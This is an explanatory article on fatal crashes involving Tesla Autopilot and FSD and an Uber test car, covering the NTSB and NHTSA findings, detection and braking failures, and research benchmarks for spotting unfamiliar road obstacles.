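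Tesla told the NTSB that its vision system "did not consistently detect and track" the truck as an object or threat. This wording suggests the camera software may have detected the truck at some moments and lost it at others. No detection from the cameras ever matched one from the radar.

The Model S had a forward camera, a radar and a vision chip from the supplier Mobileye, while the Model 3 had a radar and eight cameras, three of them facing forward. The additional cameras did not prevent the same outcome. In the Model S, emergency braking for an object that the camera software could not classify depended on agreement between camera and radar. In the Model 3, emergency braking for any object depended on this agreement.

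The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also cited Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers impose such limits. Tesla's manual limited the steering feature to highways without cross traffic, but 34 roads and driveways joined the highway in the five miles around the crash. Tesla maintained that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where the system is suitable.

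### The barrier at Mountain View

The Mountain View crash began with a steering error. A Model X was following another car in a carpool lane on US Highway 101, at a point where a second carpool lane splits off to the left. A widening triangle of pavement, called a gore, separates the two lanes and ends at a concrete barrier. A crash cushion in front of the barrier is meant to absorb the energy of a collision.

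The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the cushion | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 560 feet | 64 mph | Autopilot steered left, towards the gore |
| 3.9 | 375 feet | 62 mph | Autopilot no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate |
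| 1.9 | 190 feet | 65 mph | The car was still accelerating |
| 0 | 0 | 71 mph | The car hit the cushion |

The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, so the software accelerated the car once the vehicle ahead was no longer in its path.

Investigators could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered left. The line on the right of the gore was faded, and Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost its estimate of the lane or found a stronger line on the left. The sun was also close to the camera's line of sight. The driver had complained of the same fault before. Data from his earlier commutes showed that the car had twice moved left in a similar way, apparently near the same place, and that he had corrected it within two seconds each time.

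The steering error did not have to lead to a fatal crash. When the car began to accelerate, it was about 114 metres from the cushion and could have stopped in about 55 metres under hard braking. Instead, it sped up from 62 to 71 mph, which increased its kinetic energy by about 31% before it hit the cushion.

Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking detected the cushion. Tesla, like most manufacturers, had designed and tested these functions mainly to detect vehicles. NHTSA's tests at the time used only vehicle-shaped targets and speeds up to 45 mph.

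The NTSB found that the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver didn't respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. His injuries were worse because a Toyota Prius had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph. The Prius driver survived, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver most likely would have too if California had repaired the cushion.

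### How an obstacle can be treated as open road

NHTSA's investigation of the Williston crash provides the clearest evidence about the detection failure. The Mobileye chip classified objects using a large dataset of images of the rear ends of vehicles. The side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target in that dataset.

A detector of this kind compares each part of the image with the categories it has learned. If a shape scores poorly in every category, the program may leave it off its list of objects. A planner that relies on the list then cannot distinguish the obstacle from an empty road, so the car keeps its speed or accelerates.

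The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the two later crashes. Neither investigation established which images Tesla had used to train those cars' detectors. Tesla did tell the NTSB that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification, which fits the Delray Beach crash, and the cushion at Mountain View was not a vehicle. But the cushion was also stationary, and car radars often discount stationary objects at highway speed.

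Requiring two sensors to agree before a car brakes can make it miss more obstacles. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera and a radar each detect 98% of ordinary cars ahead, and that each reports a false obstacle once in 1,000 opportunities. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces detection only slightly, to about 96%, and cuts false alarms to one in a million. But if the camera detects the side of a trailer only 10% of the time and the radar 50%, the car will brake for only 5% of trailers. A rule that works well for familiar obstacles can therefore fail for unfamiliar ones.

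The industry knew that its systems had trouble with crossing traffic. An NHTSA-sponsored project reported in 2011 that test systems recognised crossing vehicles very late or not at all, and that braking for them might increase false alarms. After the Williston crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing target. Up to the 2016 model year, none of the companies NHTSA surveyed had designed their cars' emergency braking to handle crossing traffic.

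In January 2017 NHTSA closed the case without identifying a defect, because the systems had performed as designed. That conclusion is reasonable for emergency braking, which was no worse in the Tesla than in other cars, but less convincing for Autopilot, which let a driver set a speed of 74 mph on a road where trucks could cross.

In June 2018, three months after the Mountain View crash, Tesla introduced a partial remedy called Drivable Space, which used the cameras to estimate where the open road ahead ended. If the car approached that boundary, it sounded a warning and braked as hard as it could, without requiring confirmation from the radar. The car could therefore respond to some objects that its software could not identify. Tesla intended the feature mainly to warn drivers and make crashes less severe, and it gave at most 2.5 seconds of warning.

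The Delray Beach crash happened more than eight months later. The NTSB did not report whether Drivable Space was active on that car, so the crash does not show whether the feature worked.

### Testing programs on unfamiliar objects

No training set can contain every object that might fall off a truck, so researchers test how well programs detect objects outside the categories they have learned. They typically train a program on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with 19 categories, and then give it images that contain other things. The program scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to an unfamiliar object.

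Several public benchmarks supply the test images. Lost and Found consists of real street scenes in which researchers placed small objects, such as boxes, on the road. Fishyscapes combines images from Lost and Found with synthetic scenes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, calls Fishyscapes a pioneering test of whether programs can estimate their own uncertainty. RoadAnomaly contains images of unusual dangers on real roads.

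*SAFe* (2026) describes the two parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan. AnomalyTrack contains larger unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene, and ObstacleTrack contains small obstacles on the road surface.

A common measure is the false-positive rate when 95% of obstacle pixels are found, or FPR95. Researchers lower the detection threshold until the program flags 95% of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. They then count how many of the other pixels it has wrongly flagged:

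FPR95 = wrongly flagged pixels / all pixels that do not belong to an unfamiliar object

A perfect program would score 0%, and one that rated pixels at random would score 95%, because it would have to flag 95% of the image to find 95% of the obstacle pixels.

*OoDDINO* (2025) presents a method that first looks for unfamiliar objects as a whole and then selects the pixels within them. Adding it to RPL, an earlier program, reduced false positives on three tests:

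| Test | FPR95 of RPL alone | FPR95 of RPL with OoDDINO |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, AnomalyTrack | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, ObstacleTrack | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| RoadAnomaly | 17.74% | 4.78% |

Combining OoDDINO with a different program, RbA, lowered the RoadAnomaly figure to 2.11%. On AnomalyTrack, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 2.89% with a method that needs no retraining. That is about the same as the result of an older program, Maskomaly.

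In an image with two million background pixels, a rate of 7.8% means 156,000 false positives, while 0.06% means 1,200. FPR95 does not show whether these pixels are clustered or scattered, although even 1,200 could form one convincing false obstacle if they are close together, or be easy to ignore if they are scattered.

Scoring by pixels can also hide missed objects. If a test contains one large obstacle of 9,600 pixels and four small ones of 100 pixels each, a program could find 95% of the obstacle pixels without detecting any of the small obstacles. A newer benchmark, OoDIS, labels each object separately so that researchers can measure how many objects a program finds.

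The benchmark also differs from a real car in how the threshold is chosen. Researchers set it using the correct answers for the test images, but a car's designers have to set it before they know what the car will encounter. With the same threshold, a system that detects 95% of obstacle pixels in the test may detect a much smaller share on a different road.

Most of these tests also use single images, but a car has to keep detecting an obstacle as it approaches. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) introduces four video benchmarks, evaluates 11 methods on them, and argues that using information from earlier frames makes detection more accurate and more consistent. In the Delray Beach crash, Tesla said, its software did not track the truck consistently from one moment to the next.

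### Marking space as occupied without naming the object

Occupancy prediction is the main alternative to recognising every object. The program divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is filled. Many versions also assign each cube a category, such as road or vehicle, but the planner can avoid filled cubes whatever their label, including those of a trailer the program has not recognised.

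The third dimension helps with trailers in particular. The lower edge of the trailer at Delray Beach was 3.6 feet (about 1.1 metres) above the road. An accurate occupancy map would show empty cubes near the ground and filled ones above them, at the height of the car's windshield and roof. It would show an overhead sign as filled cubes well above the car, so the planner would not need to brake.

The size of the cubes limits what the map can show. Covering an area of 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6 metres takes about 307,000 cubes, each half a metre wide. A toolbox 20 centimetres on each side would fill only about 6% of one cube. Halving the width of the cubes would make the toolbox easier to represent but require eight times as many cubes, about 2.5 million.

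A camera-based occupancy prediction program also learns from examples which parts of space are filled, so it may misjudge unfamiliar objects even though it does not have to name them. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* that existing methods focus on familiar scenes, which increases the risk that they will miss or misinterpret unusual objects.

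Zhang and colleagues built a program that predicts which cubes of space are occupied and also flags unfamiliar objects. It gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar cube a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one 65.5% of the time, a measure called AuROC. Guessing would achieve 50%.

That result measures whether the program recognises an object as unfamiliar, so it is less alarming than it sounds. A car whose program mislabelled a trailer as a building could still stop for it if the program had correctly marked the space as filled. The label matters more when the planner has to determine whether the car can safely drive over or through something, such as a plastic bag or a cloud of steam.

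Losing a camera causes a more basic failure. *M²-Occ* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the front camera's images from an ordinary occupancy program, it failed to detect the road and vehicles in the blind spot ahead. The researchers' own program used the surrounding context to fill in much of the missing area, including the road and large vehicles, but it still had difficulty with small objects such as distant pedestrians. Context probably helps even less with debris, since the surrounding road gives little clue that something has fallen onto it.

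## The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, 2018

Investigators of the Tesla and Ford crashes often could not establish what the software had detected. The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, left a much fuller record. The self-driving unit of the ride-hailing company Uber, which owned the car, gave the NTSB data on when the car detected the victim, how it labelled her, where it predicted she would go and what it planned to do.

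At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a point with no crosswalk. The road was divided and had a 45 mph limit. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat to supervise it.

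According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber was in effect developing a Level 4 system. But during testing, the car depended on its operator much as a Level 2 car depends on its driver. The crash is therefore evidence about unfinished software and how one company tested it, and is only indirect evidence about the robotaxis that carry passengers today.

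### The last six seconds

The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out how the program interpreted the data. The timeline below is slightly shortened and uses the more precise speeds from the final report:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted movement and the car's response |
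|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will travel along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between staying still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will travel along the left lane |
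| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown | Will stay still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Will be fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the program recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

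The car slowed by about 5 mph in the last few seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, nearly four times the distance it needed to stop under hard braking. The sensors therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, and the failure came in the later steps, from classification to the decision to brake.

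### How the program failed to predict her path

Uber's program could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019), the technology writer Brad Templeton suggests this was probably because she was walking a bicycle. He adds that cameras should have been better than lidar at recognising this combination from a distance, and that the NTSB published almost nothing about how the camera software classified her. In the forward camera's recording, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

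A wrong label should not be fatal on its own, because a program can track an object's movement without knowing what the object is. Uber's program normally did so, but whenever it changed an object's label, as it did repeatedly with Herzberg, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

Those earlier positions would have been enough to predict the crash. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb when the radar detected her, and she entered the left through lane 1.7 seconds later. Based on the width of the road, she walked roughly another 10 feet in that time, a pace of about 1.8 metres per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.4 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the car reached her. That is when the program found her partly in the car's path. If the program had projected her path this way when she entered the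 left lane, the car would still have been 74 metres away and could have stopped with gentle braking of about 2.7 metres per second squared.

Instead, the program relied on the goal it assigned to each type of object. It normally assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along it. Unknown objects had no goal, so the program assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. While Herzberg was in the left lane, both assumptions implied that the car could safely pass her.

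Templeton considers the lost tracking history the real technical error, more serious than the wrong labels. The timeline suggests it was not the only serious flaw. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed the same, so the program could build up a new history. Herzberg moved nearly two metres sideways in that time, yet the program still predicted that the "bicycle" would follow the left lane. The program seems to have given more weight to the assumed goal than to the movement its sensors were measuring.

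Another flaw, according to the NTSB's final report, was that the program did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road if they were not near a crosswalk. It could still identify them as pedestrians and, if it kept labelling them that way, predict from their measured speed that they would cross. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported instead that the program could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Templeton had written the same and later corrected it.

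Uber's software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so Templeton concludes that its failure to assign a goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks played no role in the crash. He is right about the sequence of events, but the omission shows how little Uber's engineers had allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for these encounters. By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

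### Why the car did not brake hard

The program recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but three of Uber's design rules then prevented hard braking.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. When the program detected an emergency, it first suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the program checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but the program did not alert the operator that the second had begun.

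If the hazard remained, the program calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently, a reasonable fear for an unfinished system. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those rear-end collisions followed needless braking.

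The rule against braking hard to soften a crash is harder to defend. By the end of the one-second delay, the program had checked the hazard again and still predicted a collision, so a false alarm was now less likely. Hard braking could still have reduced the harm to the person in front, but because the collision looked unavoidable, the rules called for less braking than if the car could still have stopped.

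The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of what braking could have achieved. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22.3 metres left. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was above Uber's limit. If the car had braked at the limit of 7 immediately, its speed v at the point of impact would have been given by

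v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60

which makes v about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph. A car at that speed has only a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph.

But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. After t seconds, it would have lost 2.5t² metres per second of speed and travelled 19.3t − (5/6)t³ metres. It would therefore have covered the 22.3 metres in about 1.24 seconds, slowed by 3.8 metres per second, and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph.

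| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened: no emergency braking | 39 mph |
| Increasing at Uber's limit of 5 metres per second squared each second | 35 mph |
| Increasing at 20 metres per second squared each second, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, up to 7 | 23 mph |
| 7 metres per second squared at once | 17 mph |
| 9 metres per second squared at once, about what police found the car could do on that road | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

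These figures are based on brakes that respond instantly, and they leave out that the car was already slowing slightly for the turn. They also place Herzberg at the point of impact, although a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

On these figures, removing the one-second delay would have made little difference if the limit on how quickly braking could increase had stayed in place. The program's late recognition of the danger mattered more. If it had recognised the danger 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 metres away, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit.

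### Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so either system might have misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to decide which command to follow if both systems tried to brake at once.

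Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

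Volvo was testing its own product, however, and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its results are also better than the system's specifications suggest. Volvo designed the system to respond to pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed, and to slow the car by at most 28 mph, so it would still have been moving at about 15 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided more independent evidence by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

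The factory system would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, and that in some respects its own system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one it had switched off.

### The operator and Uber's safety culture

Volvo's emergency braking was off and Uber's own was restricted, so Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. Its rules required her to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake.

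Video from inside the car shows that the safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. *Death By Uber 4*, a critical essay on the case by Marc Green, reports another account from her, that she was using the messaging app Slack for work.

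The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Even a driver watching the road might not have noticed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still coming out of a curve. It reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, where a driver would have had a clear view of her under the street lights. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment. The stopping-distance formula gives a longer margin, about 2.7 seconds.

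The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The Board attributed all three to the inadequacy of Uber's safety culture, the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation manages risk.

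Plenty of evidence supported that judgment. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had the safety manager's duties but no background in safety. The unit's list of core values included "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter," according to IEEE Spectrum.

Uber banned phones at the wheel and had cameras that could have detected violations, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators on video breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had completed the crash route 73 times in autonomous mode.

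About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Previously, one employee watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Templeton finds the decision baffling, since Uber had 254 operators in Tempe for 40 cars. A second person might have noticed Herzberg, and would probably have made it harder for the driver to watch a show.

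### Whether the software was the main cause

The Board's statement of probable cause does not list the driving software as a cause or contributing factor. The Board reasoned that test software is bound to have errors and limitations, and that how dangerous these are depends on the other protections in place. The last of those protections that night was the operator. Templeton agrees, arguing that every company's test cars have had flaws that would cause a crash if the safety driver were negligent, so blaming those flaws would amount to blaming road testing itself.

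Green reaches the opposite conclusion. He accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but calls it astonishing that the Board explained at length how poorly people monitor reliable automation, then named the person monitoring it as the probable cause. He suspects that "probable cause" in practice means the last event that could have changed the outcome, which tends to point to whoever was at the controls. He thinks Uber, which had years and large resources, and Herzberg, who could have waited for a gap in traffic, both had better opportunities to prevent the crash than the operator did. He also criticises the Board for leaving the software's failures off its list of causes.

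That criticism is only partly fair. In separate findings, the NTSB does fault the program's failure to predict Herzberg's path, the restrictions on emergency braking and the decision to switch off Volvo's system. Green also argues that the car should have alerted the operator to take over much earlier. That would be a strong objection to a Level 3 system, which lets people look away until it asks them to take over, but Uber's operators had to watch the road at all times.

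The Board's reasoning is convincing for the misclassifications, because programs often misclassify objects and Uber could not have found every such error before testing. The reasoning is less convincing for the braking rules and the disabling of Volvo's system, which were deliberate choices with predictable effects. Uber knew that its car would not brake hard in some emergencies, and it relied on one person, whom it hardly supervised, to intervene.

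Any one of several changes could have prevented Herzberg's death: an operator watching the road, a program that kept a record of her earlier positions, or quite possibly Volvo's standard braking. No calculation can show which missing safeguard was the main cause. Better supervision and working emergency brakes would have made testing safe while the software was still unreliable. The timeline shows that the software was not fit to drive at 45 mph without a human.

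The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put less emphasis on the operator than the Board's formal wording does. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. The NTSB stresses that its findings do not assign blame. In a separate court case, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, according to BTW Media (2026).

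The Board named two further contributing factors, one of which was Herzberg's decision to cross there. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away, and she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgment. But the median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

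The other was Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Companies whose test cars had an operator on board did not have to apply for permission or explain how they would manage risk. The state had set up an oversight committee in 2015, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it met only twice. Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies. California, by contrast, required a permit, operator training and earlier testing under controlled conditions.

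### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the design choices that contributed to the crash:

| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
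|---|---|
| A new label erased the object's tracking history | The program used all earlier positions, whatever the label |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal | The program could predict that they would cross |
| The program suppressed braking for one second in an emergency | No suppression |
| No hard braking merely to soften a crash | Hard braking even if it could not prevent the crash |
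| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking off | Both on |
| One operator, with rare video checks | Two operators, with a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds |

Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority, so that Volvo's system could stay on. Within nine months, these changes had resolved both technical reasons for switching it off.

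Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The software predicted that she would cross the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

The result is plausible, since gentle braking would have been enough at that distance, according to the earlier calculation. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash whose details its engineers already knew, and software that handles one known case well can still fail when a different person crosses in a different way. The simulation also could not show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but its cars were then driving at 25 mph or less,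 much slower than the car in the crash.

In his testimony to the US Senate, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), Sumwalt acknowledged Uber's improvements but said the NTSB remained concerned about the many other companies running similar tests. It had asked NHTSA to make every such company submit a safety self-assessment, and to check whether each company's safeguards were adequate. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

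NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers did not yet agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest approach for the time being. According to BTW Media, both recommendations were still open in July 2026. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber's self-driving unit in 2024, after Uber had sold the unit to another developer, Aurora. Arizona has since added rules on notification and certification, but they still rely largely on companies' own statements that their cars comply.

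## Tesla's camera-only system in glare, fog and dust

In late November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's most capable Level 2 system, killed a 71-year-old woman, Johna Story, on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. The low sun was shining towards the car's cameras, so the failure may have begun with poor images. In the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, by contrast, the sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop.

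AP's *US to probe Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ system after pedestrian killed* gives the police account. Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November, two vehicles collided, partly because of sun glare, and blocked one lane. Two people travelling in a Toyota 4Runner pulled up and went to help direct the traffic. A 2021 Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of its occupants, Story, who was on foot. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, which computer logs often use.

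Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead, according to Carscoops. Futurism reports that the car veered left without slowing down as a man waved at it, then moved right and hit Story. That description does not establish whether the software or the driver was steering. Police did not charge the driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the case was settled on undisclosed terms. No trial therefore examined what the software had detected.

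### NHTSA's investigation

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The report may not have been late, because the deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash. On 28 June, Tesla began work on an update to the part of FSD that checks whether the cameras are impaired.

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. The evaluation covers about 2.4 million cars, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a nonprofit, told AP that in the earlier Autopilot investigation NHTSA had put the responsibility on the driver. He thought NHTSA was now asking whether the system could detect hazards properly, regardless of how attentive the driver was.

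In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear on its own. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside that definition because the car has wipers and headlights.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA learned of two of the crashes from Tesla and the rest from crash reports or the news media. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

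The agency found that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nine crashes is a small number for a system in such wide use. According to the investor site MarketBeat, a Tesla representative said in April 2026 that customers would soon have driven 10 billion miles on FSD. That is roughly one known crash of this kind per billion miles. Most of those miles were presumably in good visibility, so the rate in glare or fog must be higher.

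The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla's automated reporting system also receives nothing if a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, so the most severe crashes are among the easiest to miss.

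NHTSA has narrowed its definition of the alleged defect since 2024. It first asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. It now asks whether FSD detects that its cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time. Tesla could therefore correct the defect under the current definition without improving what the cameras can detect.

### How glare, fog and dust reduce contrast

A camera program picks out an object by the differences in brightness and colour between the object and its background. Fog droplets and dust particles weaken those differences in two ways. They scatter away some of the light coming from the object, and they scatter other light, such as daylight or the car's own headlights, into the lens. In even fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If V is the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains, a common definition of visibility, then the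 share that remains at distance d is

C = 0.05^(d/V)

For a car travelling at 65 mph, the formula gives these values:

| Distance to the obstacle | Contrast left if visibility is 200 metres | Contrast left if visibility is 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres (hard braking alone) | 41% | 17% |
| 104 metres (hard braking after a 1.5-second reaction) | 21% | 4% |
| 150 metres | 11% | 1% |

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes the camera-only system as essentially blind in such conditions, though in fog, at least, the loss of vision is more gradual. The lane lines just ahead may stay sharp while a truck at stopping distance has almost disappeared, so a program can keep steering accurately long after it has lost the ability to stop in time.

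Suppose a program needs 10% of the normal contrast to detect a vehicle. When fog reduces visibility to 100 metres, it will detect the vehicle at 77 metres. A car that takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop within that distance from about 53 mph, but not from 65 mph. Dust has much the same effect as fog, except that a car can drive into a dust cloud within a second or two.

In glare, sunlight scatters inside the lens and adds brightness across the image. Suppose a pixel pointed at the road normally registers 6,000 photons, or particles of light, and one pointed at a dark car registers 4,000, making the car a third darker than the road. If glare adds 54,000 photons to each pixel, the counts become 60,000 and 58,000, and the car is only about 3% darker.

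The counts for the road and the car still differ by 2,000 photons, about eight times the random variation in each count, which is roughly the square root of 60,000, or 245. Software might therefore recover the car from the raw counts. But if a pixel can register no more than 50,000 photons, the camera records the same white for both, and no later processing of that image can separate them. A shorter exposure may keep both counts below the limit, though it also makes the shadows darker.

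Condensation can also form between the camera lens and its outer cover in cold or humid weather, sometimes without the system detecting it, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

### Detecting that the cameras are impaired

An object detector that misses a truck in fog produces the same empty list as it would on a clear road. FSD therefore needs a separate check on whether the images are good enough to drive by, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla introduced the system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021.

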